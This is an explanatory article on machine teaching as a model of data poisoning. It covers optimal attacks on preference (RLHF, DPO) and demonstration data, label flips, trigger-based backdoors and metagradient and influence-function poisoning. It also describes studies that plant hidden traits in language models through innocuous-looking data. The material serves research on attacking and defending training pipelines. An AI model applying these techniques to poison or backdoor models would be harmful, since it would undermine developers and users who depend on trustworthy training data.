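# Optimal teaching as a model of attackers who poison preference and demonstration data

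## Teaching and poisoning as one mathematical problem

In machine teaching, a branch of machine learning theory, a teacher has a target model in mind, knows how the learner turns examples into a model, and looks for the smallest set of examples that will produce the target. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or changes training examples so that the model trained on them does what the attacker wants.

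Research on teaching and research on poisoning developed separately. Work on teaching was mostly about students and lessons. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that wrote signatures for computer worms. But the mathematics is nearly the same, so a result on how few examples a teacher needs also applies, with some amendments, to how few an attacker needs.

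The amendments matter in practice because developers shape the behavior of language models with small, influential datasets of answers for the model to imitate and people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Both kinds of data may come, by design, from many people, as NIST notes, and any of them could be the attacker.

### Teaching a learner you know

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) starts with a task simple enough to do by hand, in which a learner has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1. Numbers below the cutoff are negative and the rest are positive. The learner is consistent, meaning it makes no errors on its training examples.

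When n examples arrive at random, the typical gap between neighbors is about 1/n, and the learner knows only that the cutoff lies between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. To get within a distance ε of the truth, it needs about 1/ε examples, or roughly 1,000 for an error of 0.001. A learner that picks its own points and asks for their labels can do a binary search. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so it needs about log₂(1/ε) questions, or around ten for the same accuracy. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs only two examples however small ε is, a negative one just below the cutoff and a positive one just above it, no more than ε apart.

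Two examples are also enough for some problems that look harder. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. To teach it a flat boundary in a space of any dimension, the teacher picks two points that are mirror images of each other across the boundary.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a report that became a journal article in 1995, gave this idea its classic measure. Take a class C of concepts, each of which labels every item positive or negative. A teaching set for a concept c is a set of labeled examples that only c, out of the whole class, agrees with. Some concepts have small teaching sets and others need large ones, and the teaching dimension goes by the worst case:

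TD(C) = the maximum, over all concepts c in C, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c.

If the cutoffs lie on a finite grid, so that two examples can single one out exactly, their teaching dimension is two.

The definition requires a teaching set to work on every consistent learner. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing beforehand that the seventh item in some list stands for the seventh concept, and then one example would be enough to teach any concept. Later models let the learner use the fact that a teacher chose the examples, but still forbid such codes. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) studies one of these models, non-clashing teaching.

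The hardest concept in a class can take far more examples to teach than a typical one. Goldman and Kearns give a class in which one concept labels every item positive, and each of the others labels everything positive except a single item. To teach the all-positive concept, the teacher has to show every item, since any item left out might be the exception. To teach one of the others, the teacher only has to show the exception. Without the all-positive concept, the teaching dimension of the class drops to one. The VC dimension, the usual measure of how many random examples a learner needs, is only one for the original class, so it does not reflect this difficulty. The number of examples a poisoning attack needs therefore depends heavily on the target, and a bound for the hardest target in a class may have little relevance to a particular attacker's goal.

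Most learners in use do not keep a list of surviving concepts. They minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits the data. Zhu and colleagues therefore write teaching as a two-level problem. With θ† for the target model and θ(D) for the model that the learner reaches from data D, one version reads:

minimize cost(D) over all datasets D,

subject to distance(θ(D), θ†) ≤ ε, where θ(D) minimizes the learner's training loss on D.

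The inner problem, in the last clause, is ordinary training. The teacher solves the outer problem and can influence the model only by choosing its data. If the teacher minimizes the number of examples, and θ† must be the only concept consistent with them, the problem reduces to finding the smallest teaching set. In another version, the teacher has a fixed data budget and tries to get the model as close to the target as possible. *Machine Teaching*, the research page of Xiaojin Zhu at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes the subject as "the control of machine learning."

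The best data for teaching a target can look inconsistent with it. For example, suppose a learner uses ridge regression to fit a line through the origin, with a penalty for steepness. From a single point (x, y), it estimates the slope as xy/(x² + λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 1 and the target slope is 1, the point (1, 1) lies on the target line but produces an estimate of one half. To teach the target slope with a point at x = 1, the teacher has to show (1, 2), which lies well off the line. Poisoned examples therefore need not resemble the behavior they are meant to produce, so a defender who searches the data for that behavior may miss them.

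Finding the best data is hard in general. Goldman and Kearns show that finding a smallest teaching set is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem. Each example rules out some of the rival concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

### From teacher to attacker

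Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, made the connection explicit. They describe "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker", with the machine learning system in the place of the student, and they used it to compute attacks on several simple models. Surveys of poisoning have since adopted the two-level form as the general description of the problem, among them *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). In Mei and Zhu's version, with D₀ for the original training data, the attacker solves:

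minimize risk(θ(D)) + effort(D, D₀) over all permitted datasets D,

subject to θ(D) being the result of the learner's own training on D.

Risk here measures how far the trained model falls short of what the attacker wants. The formula has three ingredients that the teacher's problem lacks, and a fourth, less obvious difference is in θ(D).

The first difference is that a teacher usually starts with no data, while an attacker has to contend with a clean dataset, which can greatly change how many examples are needed. In the cutoff example, suppose there are 1,000 clean examples spread evenly over the interval, the true cutoff is 0.5, and an attacker wants the learner to choose 0.7. About 200 clean examples lie between the two values, all labeled positive. No cutoff can fit both the clean data and the attacker's data, so suppose the learner picks the one that makes the fewest errors. The attacker's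 best strategy is to add negative examples just below 0.7, and a little over 200 are enough. With 10,000 clean examples, it takes a little over 2,000. In this toy case, the poison count (the number of poisoned examples) grows with the clean data, while the poison rate (their share of the training set) stays fixed. Whether real attacks behave this way is one of the more important empirical questions about poisoning.

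The problem also specifies which changes the attacker may make. Mei and Zhu, for example, let the attacker add or alter at most B items. Limits can also apply to labels. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who may choose any example but must label it correctly, from a lying teacher, who can give any example any label. The security literature makes the same distinction with the term clean-label poisoning, which NIST uses for attacks where the attacker controls the examples and someone else labels them. The teacher who needed only two examples for the cutoff was honest, so a learner can be steered even when every label is correct.

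The effort term represents the attacker's wish to stay unnoticed. A large change to the data is more likely to be noticed, so the attacker accepts a somewhat worse result in exchange for a smaller change. The optimal attack depends on how the size of a change is measured, which is a modeling choice.

The last difference is knowledge of the learner. Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely, and they call this a strong assumption. In ridge regression, a teacher who believes that λ is 1 can show the point (1, 2) to teach a slope of 1. If λ is really 2, the learner gets a slope of two thirds instead. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher who is unsure of λ cannot hit the target exactly with any finite dataset. The teacher can still get close, since the point (100, 100) gives a slope above 0.999 in both cases. But a suspicious analyst would look first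 at a point that far out, so not knowing the learner makes the attack somewhat easier to detect.

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. NIST concedes that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system performs against the worst possible adversary. An adaptive attacker sees the learner's current state and chooses the next example accordingly, as a private tutor would.

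### Demonstrations and preferences

According to NIST's outline, developers first train a language model to predict text from the internet. They then fine-tune it on example answers, fit a reward model to human comparisons, and train the language model to earn high reward. The model's behavior depends heavily on these later stages, which use both demonstrations (the example answers) and preference data (the comparisons).

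Demonstrations are examples of behavior to imitate. Behavior cloning uses them directly, by copying the actions. The learner treats each demonstration as a list of situations and the actions taken in them, and adjusts its policy π (the rule that assigns probabilities to actions a in a situation s) to make those actions as likely as possible. It does this by minimizing −Σ log π(a|s) over the demonstrations. Fine-tuning a language model on prompts with answers is also behavior cloning, where the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word. A poisoned demonstration affects this kind of learner directly, by showing it the behavior the attacker wants it to copy.

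Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward function, a score for states and actions under which the demonstrator's behavior makes sense. The learner can then look for the policy that scores best. Poisoned demonstrations affect this policy indirectly, through the inferred reward. An attacker who shifts the reward can change what the learner does in situations that no demonstration covered, but cannot dictate an action outright. Many rewards fit the same behavior, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal, so the attacker's influence depends partly on how the learner chooses among rewards that fit equally well.

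Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which one is better. To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about where they come from, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

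The probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50 percent when the rewards are equal, 73 percent when A's reward is one point higher, and 95 percent when it is three points higher.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses this formula in two phases. The learner first finds the reward function that makes the recorded labels most probable. It then trains the policy π to maximize the average of

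r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this phase. The second term penalizes the new policy for drifting away from the reference, and β sets how severely. A poisoned comparison has to travel through both phases. It bends the reward, and the bent reward pulls on the policy against the penalty.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, merges the phases. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known property of the policy that solves the second phase: the reward can be read off from it, as r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The quantity Z(x) is difficult to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where only the difference between two responses to one prompt matters, and Z(x) cancels. What is left is a loss that involves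 no separate reward model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it is

−log σ( β log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)) ),

averaged over the dataset. Minimizing it makes w more likely relative to l than it was under the reference policy. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes this objective as the foundation of modern methods for aligning models with preferences. The substitution does not make DPO and RLHF interchangeable in every circumstance, as the title of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) already indicates.

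Both methods fit the two-level form directly. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who wants to bring the learner's policy within ε of a target policy π† by adding as few comparisons as possible to a clean dataset. This is the teacher's problem with comparisons in place of examples and a policy in place of the model.

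The connection to older work is even closer in the simplified setting they analyze, where the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of numerical features of the prompt and response. A comparison then affects the fitted reward only through its label and the difference between the two responses' features. Fitting the reward becomes logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome and one of the learners that Mei and Zhu had attacked ten years earlier. DPO also becomes logistic regression if the policies are log-linear, the corresponding simplification for policies. The unknown is then the difference between the policy's parameters and those of the reference policy.

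### Injections, flips and backdoors

An injection adds new examples to a dataset. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on fine-tuning data, lets its attacker insert a small number of prompts with answers. The attacker cannot alter the model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. Injecting examples is easy because, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) observes, organizations typically collect fine-tuning data through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities and find it difficult to vet.

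A label flip reverses which of two responses is marked as better without changing the responses themselves. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, and 90 of them prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score is log(90/10), or about 2.2 points, higher than B's. An attacker who can flip labels needs 41 flips to put B ahead, 51 votes to 49. An attacker who can only add votes needs 81 for B, about twice as many, because each flip also takes a vote away from A.

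This count, which favors flips, holds only when every comparison is between the same two answers. An attacker who injects comparisons can also choose the prompt and write both responses. Nika and colleagues assume that this attacker can produce a pair with any difference in features, and so can push the reward in whatever direction helps most. An attacker who flips labels can only use the pairs already in the dataset.

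An attacker may use either injection or flipping to create a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a rare phrase or a particular topic, and without it the model behaves normally. Once the model is in use, either the attacker or a user who happens to include the trigger has to supply it.

In the cutoff example, the attacker needed 200 poisoned examples to counter 200 clean ones. A backdoor can avoid this requirement. If its trigger never occurs in the clean data, no clean example directly contradicts what the attacker teaches about it, and the attacker is in nearly the same position as a teacher whose student has no other training data. This works only if the model can learn an exception for the trigger, which a large neural network can do but a single cutoff cannot. This is a reason to expect backdoors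 to need few poisoned examples, though it is not yet evidence that they do.

### What counts as evidence

Only a proof can rule out every attack below a certain size, but a proof applies only where its assumptions hold. The assumptions in this field are strong. Besides the linear rewards and made-to-order pairs, Nika and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the environment. NIST states that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use. A theorem about a simpler learner is therefore best read as a guide to what makes an attack on a large language model easy or hard, since the actual number of poisoned examples needed may be quite different.

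Running the attacker's optimization produces a poisoned dataset. If 50 poisoned examples achieve the attacker's goal, the attacker needs at most 50. But failing to find an attack doesn't reliably show that none exists, because the search may have been poor. Mei and Zhu could solve the problem efficiently because their learners were simple enough to replace the inner training problem with a set of equations. This isn't possible for neural networks, and the methods that *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* reviews for them are largely heuristics.

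Experiments train real models on poisoned data, and their results can contradict expectations that theory had not ruled out. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of very different sizes, trained on very different amounts of clean text. But an experimenter who writes the poison by hand has not solved the outer problem, so a success shows that the attack works, not that it is the most efficient one. A failure shows even less, because a better-designed attack might have succeeded. Experimenters also give themselves access to the training data, which a real attacker would have to gain.

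Finding out whether anyone does get it requires observing systems in use. A confirmed case would be strong evidence that someone does, but finding none would be only weak evidence that no one does, because the attacker in Mei and Zhu's formula also minimizes the chance of being noticed.

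## Computed attacks on small models and deep networks

Practical methods mostly rely on a derivative that measures how the trained model changes when one number in the training data changes slightly. An attacker can use this derivative to improve the poison step by step, much as ordinary training improves a model. Finding the most effective poison by trial and error would require retraining the model on every candidate dataset, and even small datasets allow too many candidates.

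### Replacing training with an equation

Mei and Zhu worked out this derivative for learners whose training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. The loss has zero slope at the bottom of the bowl, and this optimality condition identifies the trained model regardless of how training reached it. (The general form, which allows for constraints on the model, is called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions.) Mei and Zhu replace the training problem with this condition, which turns two nested problems into one, and then differentiate the condition.

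The earlier example of ridge regression on a single point (x, y) shows how this works. With θ for the slope, the learner's loss is lowest where

(x² + λ)θ − xy = 0.

If y rises slightly, θ has to rise by x/(x² + λ) times as much to keep the left side at zero. For x = 1 and λ = 1, that factor is one half. Raising the slope from one half to 1 therefore requires raising y from 1 to 2, the same answer as before.

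Here the derivative is the same for every y, so a single step is enough. Usually it changes with the data, so the attacker takes a small step, retrains the model, recalculates the derivative and repeats, moving any values that leave the permitted range back to the nearest permitted ones. The procedure needs data that can change continuously, such as numerical features. Mei and Zhu left all-or-nothing changes, such as flipped labels, for later work.

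Their first experiment used 1,600 wines, each with 11 numerical features and a label for high or low quality. The hypothetical attacker could change the features but not the labels, and wanted training to produce a target model, a support vector machine that uses only alcohol content. For comparison, Mei and Zhu tried a naive attack that moves each wine just far enough for the target model to classify it correctly with room to spare. Both attacks reached the target. Measured by total change to the data, the naive attack took an effort of 515 and the computed one took 370, or 28 percent less. The computed attack took less effort partly because it left some wines alone, since small changes to examples already classified with a comfortable margin don't affect a support vector machine.

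The second experiment attacked a spam filter based on logistic regression and trained on 4,601 emails, each described by 57 features recording how often certain words and characters appear in it. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit". An obvious way to do this is to set the count for "credit" to zero in every email, which takes an effort of 390. The computed attack lowered the count in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer helped to tell them apart. This took an effort of 232, about 40 percent less.

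These savings are modest, and the comparison favors the computed attacks because they were optimized for the same measure of effort used to compare them. The experiments also put no limit on how many examples the attacker could change, so they measure how far the data has to move but provide little information about how many examples the attacker must poison.

### Why the cost measure shapes the poison

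The best attack depends on how one measures effort. For example, a regression might have five points, where x is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and y is 102, 101, 100, 99 and 98. The fitted line has a slope of −1, and an attacker who can change only the y values wants to make it flat.

Because the x values are centered on zero, the slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is −10/10. To bring it to zero, the attacker needs changes δ to the y values for which the sum of xδ is 10. Raising y by one unit adds 2 to this sum at x = 2, but only 1 at x = 1.

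If the attacker minimizes the total absolute change, a unit of change counts the same at every point, so it should go where it has the most effect, at an endpoint. Raising the last y by 5 is enough. Lowering the first y by 5 works equally well, as does splitting the 5 units between the two ends. If the attacker instead minimizes the sum of squared changes, each further unit at the same point adds more to the sum than the one before, so the attacker does best to spread the changes out and move every y by its own x.

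| x | Original y | Least squared change | Least absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 102 | 100 | 102 |
| −1 | 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 103 |
| Sum of squared changes | | 10 | 25 |
| Total absolute change | | 6 | 5 |

Mei and Zhu derive both solutions in general and apply them to the ice on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The data give the number of days the lake was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000, and the fitted line falls by about 0.1 days per year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants to hide this trend. Under the squared cost, the attack changes no year by more than about 5 days. Under the absolute cost, it can put the entire change on the final year, which gains roughly 170 days of ice.

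An attacker who can edit only one record, as is normally true of a contributor to a crowdsourced dataset, would have to use the concentrated attack, which anyone who plotted the data would spot. The spread attack makes no record look strange, but it requires access to nearly all of them. Optimal poison therefore has no typical appearance that a defender could search for, because it depends on which records the attacker can edit and how the attacker expects the defender to look for it.

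### Choosing which labels to flip

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, studied changes that gradient steps cannot handle. In one of their problems, the attacker can only flip labels. Each flip has a weight, which may represent the work involved or the risk of detection, and the total weight cannot exceed a fixed limit. A flip's gain is the amount by which it lowers the target model's loss on the training data. The attacker wants the set of flips with the largest total gain within the limit.

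This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A greedy method quickly finds an approximate answer by repeatedly taking the flip with the most gain per unit of cost. Mei and Zhu cite a guarantee that the result is at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39 percent, of the best possible total. The guarantee holds only if the attacker also checks whether the best single flip beats the whole greedy set. For example, suppose the budget is 100, one flip has a gain of 2 at a cost of 1, and another has a gain of 100 at a cost of 100. The greedy method takes the first flip, which leaves too little of the budget for the second.

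For logistic regression, the gain is the margin by which the target model disagrees with the current label. The same is true for preference data when the reward is linear, because fitting the reward is then logistic regression. The gain from flipping a comparison equals the target reward of the rejected response minus the target reward of the preferred one. If every flip has the same weight, the knapsack problem is easy, and the attacker flips the comparisons where the target reward disagrees most strongly with the annotators.

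But the total gain is only a proxy for what the attacker wants. Mei and Zhu point out that it pushes the learner toward the target but does not guarantee that the learner gets there. Some third model may fit the flipped labels better than the target does.

The greedy method also works when the effects of the attacker's changes overlap. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each new item the label of the closest training example, so adding a positive example makes the classifier label the region around it positive. A second positive example nearby adds less, because the two regions overlap. Functions with diminishing returns like this are called submodular, and the 39 percent guarantee applies to them as long as adding an example never reduces the attacker's gain. The attacker tries to cover as much space as possible with a few examples, much as Goldman and Kearns's teacher covers rival concepts.

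Mei and Zhu tested label flips on 699 breast-cancer records. The attacker wanted to reverse the sign of one feature's weight, so that a doctor reading the model would draw the opposite conclusion about that feature. Flips chosen by the greedy method raised the total gain rapidly, while random flips lowered it. Random flips chosen only from those with a positive gain raised it slowly. The budget was enough for more than 120 average flips, so the test is better evidence that choosing flips well matters than that a few flips suffice.

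### Differentiating through a whole training run

A deep network's loss is not convex, so many models can satisfy the zero-slope condition. The model that training produces depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples and when training stops.

The stopping point alone can change the best attack, even for ridge regression. Suppose the learner starts from a slope of 0, trains only on the point (1, y), and takes two gradient descent steps with a step size of 1/4. With λ = 1, it reaches a slope of 0.375y, whereas training to convergence would give 0.5y. To teach a slope of 1, the attacker therefore has to supply about (1, 2.67) instead of (1, 2).

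One solution is to differentiate the training run by tracing the effect of each training example backward from the final model through every update. The simplest version of this calculation would need terabytes of memory even to train a model on handwritten digits. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) reduce the memory needed by storing only some of the intermediate states and rerunning parts of the training to recover the rest. Their method produces the exact derivative, which they call a metagradient, and can handle models with billions of parameters.

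With standard training routines, even exactly computed metagradients were often infinite and generally of little use, because the result of training responded too erratically to small changes in the data. Engstrom and colleagues altered the network to make training smoother, for instance by scaling down its final outputs. These changes had little effect on its accuracy.

They then computed an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker could rewrite 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, a poison rate of 2.5 percent, and aimed to make the model do as badly as possible on new images of every kind. The attack lowered accuracy from 92 to 78 percent. The strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one point under the same rules, which required the poisoned images to have valid pixel values. Until then, researchers had found it hard to lower a deep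 network's accuracy by even as much as the poison rate.

The jump from under 1 point to 14 shows that a failed attack proves little about whether a network can be poisoned. These networks would have seemed nearly immune to this kind of poisoning if tested only with the best attack known in 2024.

An attacker cannot normally ask the victim to make training smoother, so Engstrom and colleagues also put the same poisoned images into the training set of a standard network. Its accuracy fell from 92.8 to 82.6 percent. The poisoned images kept most of their effect, although the second network was closely related to the first.

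On language models, they used metagradients to choose training data that would improve performance. From a pool of about 270,000 fine-tuning examples, they chose which ones to give Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and how many copies of each to include. The model scored 36.7 percent on one benchmark and 42.5 percent on another, compared with 35.2 and 41.2 percent when trained on the entire pool. A teacher could in principle choose data to lower scores in the same way, but they did not try this on a language model. Gains this small also don't suggest that choosing among ordinary examples gives a teacher much control over a model's general ability.

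### Estimating influence

A cheaper approach treats the network as if training had taken it to the bottom of a bowl after all. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example had more weight or slightly different content. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) used them to construct attacks on training sets. If an attacker changes one example z by a small amount δ, in a dataset of n examples, the estimate is

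change in θ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇z∇θL(z, θ)] δ.

L is the model's loss on the example, and the bracket describes how changing the example changes the direction in which training on it moves the model's parameters. The matrix H describes how sharply the overall loss curves around the trained model. The full expression is the same derivative that Mei and Zhu get from the optimality condition. For a large network, H is too big to invert, so researchers have to approximate it.

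Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, used such estimates to make a classifier mislabel a particular picture, such as a car as a ship. They picked the 100 most suitable of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, computed small changes to their pixels, and repeated the last of ten passes through the training data with the edited images. They tested all 2,000 pairings of 200 test images with ten target classes. The probability of the target class rose every time. The model's top prediction matched the target in 37 percent of cases, up from 10 percent before the attack, as expected when each image is paired with every class.

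Rosser and colleagues also tried a much cruder attack, replacing the same 100 training images with copies of the test picture under the wrong label. The computed edits were as effective as this attack in only some experiments, though random edits of the same size had little effect. Here the computation mostly helps the attacker avoid detection, because no training image shows the test picture or reveals the goal.

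The method worked less well on text. Rosser and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to encrypt messages by shifting each letter a given number of places, then tried to make it use a different shift. In their main example, the wrong shift became more likely, but the model still gave the right answer a high probability. They edited the numerical representations inside the model for this test, which an attacker who supplies only text could not do. They also tried changing actual words, in an experiment on a small language model trained on children's stories, and this altered some probabilities and a few predictions. The attack worked best at strengthening tendencies that a model already had.

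Other researchers have found similar problems. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) says that *Infusion* had reliable effects only on images, and that the effects of its edits shrink when transformers and language models train for longer. It also cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of removing examples or giving them more weight. Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more, even for logistic regression.

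### A preference hidden in random numbers

Despite these problems, influence estimates can be accurate enough to produce a strange effect in a language model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on almost 20,000 prompts that asked it to continue a list of numbers. The answers were random numbers between 0 and 999. The experiment used no teacher model, unlike earlier work on subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a trait from unrelated data written by a teacher that has it.

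Long and Paulo trained a copy of the model on all the numbers and estimated how much each number pushed this copy toward naming a certain animal as its favorite. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists with some of the numbers masked, so that these stayed in the input but the copy was not trained to predict them.

Before any training, the model named the elephant 17 percent of the time. Masking the 27 percent of numbers that counted most against elephants raised this to 80 percent after training. Masking 10 percent raised it to 50 percent, but masking 1 percent had very little effect. Random masking had almost no effect at any level, so the result depends almost entirely on which numbers are masked.

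Results for other animals varied widely. Cats rose from 2 to 54 percent, while animals that the model initially seldom named, such as snakes, reached only 6 to 8 percent. As with *Infusion*, strengthening some existing tendencies seems easier than creating new ones, but the starting rate does not fully determine the result, since cats started at only 2 percent.

Long and Paulo call these results preliminary and are unsure why the method works. Masking more than a quarter of the data is a large intervention, and it requires control over the training procedure, which someone who only contributes data does not have. Still, the experiment is an extreme case of teaching with data that does not resemble the target. A person reading the dataset would find only lists of random numbers, with no visible connection to elephants.

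### Finding a trait and planting it

Attribution, the task of working out which training examples caused a behavior, uses the same derivative as an attack. Both look for examples that make the behavior more likely, which an investigator would remove and an attacker would add. Long and Paulo used a single ranking to both increase and suppress a behavior. Masking the numbers ranked as most reducing the model's chance of naming elephants made it name them far more often, and masking those ranked as most increasing that chance brought the rate down to about zero.

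*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) examined both directions with ordinary text. In its datasets, a teacher model with a hidden preference for something, such as Ronald Reagan, had answered unrelated questions. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, the datasets covered four such targets and had about 4,000 poisoned answers, each with a clean counterpart. Gemma 3 12B, a larger Google model, was both teacher and student.

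The figures that follow come from Barlark's summary, so they deserve some caution. A student trained on the poisoned data mentioned the target 63 percent of the time. The researchers then used several methods to choose 1 percent of the poisoned answers to replace with clean ones. Next, they started from clean data and used the same methods to choose half of the answers to replace with poisoned ones.

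| Method of choosing | Mention rate after cleaning 1% | Mention rate after poisoning 50% |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic, the study's new method | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC, an attribution method | 37% | 9% |
| A language model as judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random choice | 61% | 0% |

The method that best removed the trait was also the best at planting it. Using half of the poisoned answers, it produced a slightly higher mention rate than the full poisoned dataset did. The other half was apparently unnecessary, as one would expect if the data contained a much smaller teaching set.

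Methods that are good at removal aren't always good at insertion, though. MAGIC was nearly as good as SwapMagic at removal but far worse at insertion. Insertion also started from poisoned answers that a teacher model had already written, so the experiment measured how well the methods chose poisoned answers but not how well they could write them. Barlark reports that the researchers found the methods slow and expensive to run and called their test case unrealistically favorable.

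If the symmetry holds more generally, publishing a better tool for tracing bad behavior to its source would also help attackers choose data, provided they have a similar enough model to run the tool on.

### How much the attacker has to know

Like Mei and Zhu's attacks, the later ones depend on detailed knowledge of the learner. Long and Paulo needed a copy of the model that had already trained on the random numbers. When they ranked the numbers with Meta's released model instead, masking those that counted most against elephants raised the rate to only 25 to 28 percent, compared with 50 to 83 percent when they used the trained copy. The best numbers to mask also varied between models, and even between random seeds and data orders for the same training recipe.

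An attacker without access to the victim's model can compute the poison on a substitute and hope that it also works on the victim. Rosser and colleagues tested this with two kinds of image classifier. Edits computed on one sometimes worked on the other, but the effect was generally weak and depended heavily on which classes were involved. Edits computed on the simpler network transferred better than edits computed on the more complex one. The metagradient attack still worked well when transferred to a standard network, but in that test the attacker knew nearly everything about the victim except the smoothing changes.

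Randomness in training adds to the attacker's uncertainty. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same dataset can yield different models because the starting weights and the grouping of examples are random. Even an attacker who knows the whole training procedure cannot predict these. Engstrom and colleagues addressed this by training a new model from a new random start at every step of their attack, which favors poison that works across many runs.

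That protection is expensive because the attacker has to pay for many training runs to get the most out of a limited number of poisoned examples. The expense makes sense for an attacker who can add only a few examples or has to keep them inconspicuous. An attacker who can add as many as needed may do just as well with crude ones.

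## Proofs about how many poisoned comparisons force a policy

For some simple learners, a formula gives the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, without a search. The formula behind the main results on preference data comes from research on teaching. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) found the size of the smallest teaching set for logistic regression, which is also used to fit a linear reward to comparisons. The classic teaching dimension describes the hardest target in a class, but Liu and Zhu calculated a separate value for each target.

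### How much one comparison can teach

Suppose the reward depends on a single feature of a response, such as its politeness, and the learner has to find the weight θ of this feature. Let x be the size of a comparison, meaning how much more polite the preferred response is than the rejected one. The learner minimizes

Σ log(1 + e^(−xθ)) + (λ/2)θ².

The sum is the Bradley–Terry loss over all comparisons, and the last term penalizes large weights. At the minimum, the pull of the comparisons balances the pull of the penalty:

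Σ x/(1 + e^(xθ)) = λθ.

Multiplying both sides by θ, and writing t for xθ, gives

Σ t/(1 + e^t) = λθ².

Here t is the difference in reward between the two responses. Each comparison contributes t/(1 + e^t) to the left side, which is at most about 0.2785, when t is about 1.28. A comparison has little effect if t is near zero, because the responses barely differ in reward, or if t is much larger than 1.28, because a learner at the target weight already predicts the label with near certainty.

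The teacher therefore needs at least λθ²/0.2785 comparisons. Liu and Zhu prove that this number, rounded up, is always enough, and that the comparisons can all be identical. With several features, θ² becomes ‖θ‖², the sum of the squared weights.

If λ is 1 and the target weight is 2, then n comparisons are enough when 0.2785n is at least 4, so the teacher needs 15. Each should have a size of about 0.49. With 14 comparisons of any size, the weight cannot exceed 1.98.

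A teacher who only wants polite responses to get the higher reward needs just one comparison, because any positive weight produces this ranking.

### Adding clean data

Nika and colleagues adapt this formula to an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing dataset. They replace λθ² with θ times the slope, at the target weight, of the learner's loss on the clean data plus the penalty. This measures how strongly the clean data and the penalty together pull the learner away from the target.

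Suppose the dataset in the example has 100 clean comparisons, and in each one people preferred the less polite response, with a politeness gap of 0.64. A poisoned comparison has the most effect at this same gap, which is 1.28 divided by the target weight of 2. Each clean comparison adds 1.28/(1 + e^(−1.28)), or 1, to the requirement. The requirement rises from 4 to 104, so the attacker needs 374 poisoned comparisons instead of 15.

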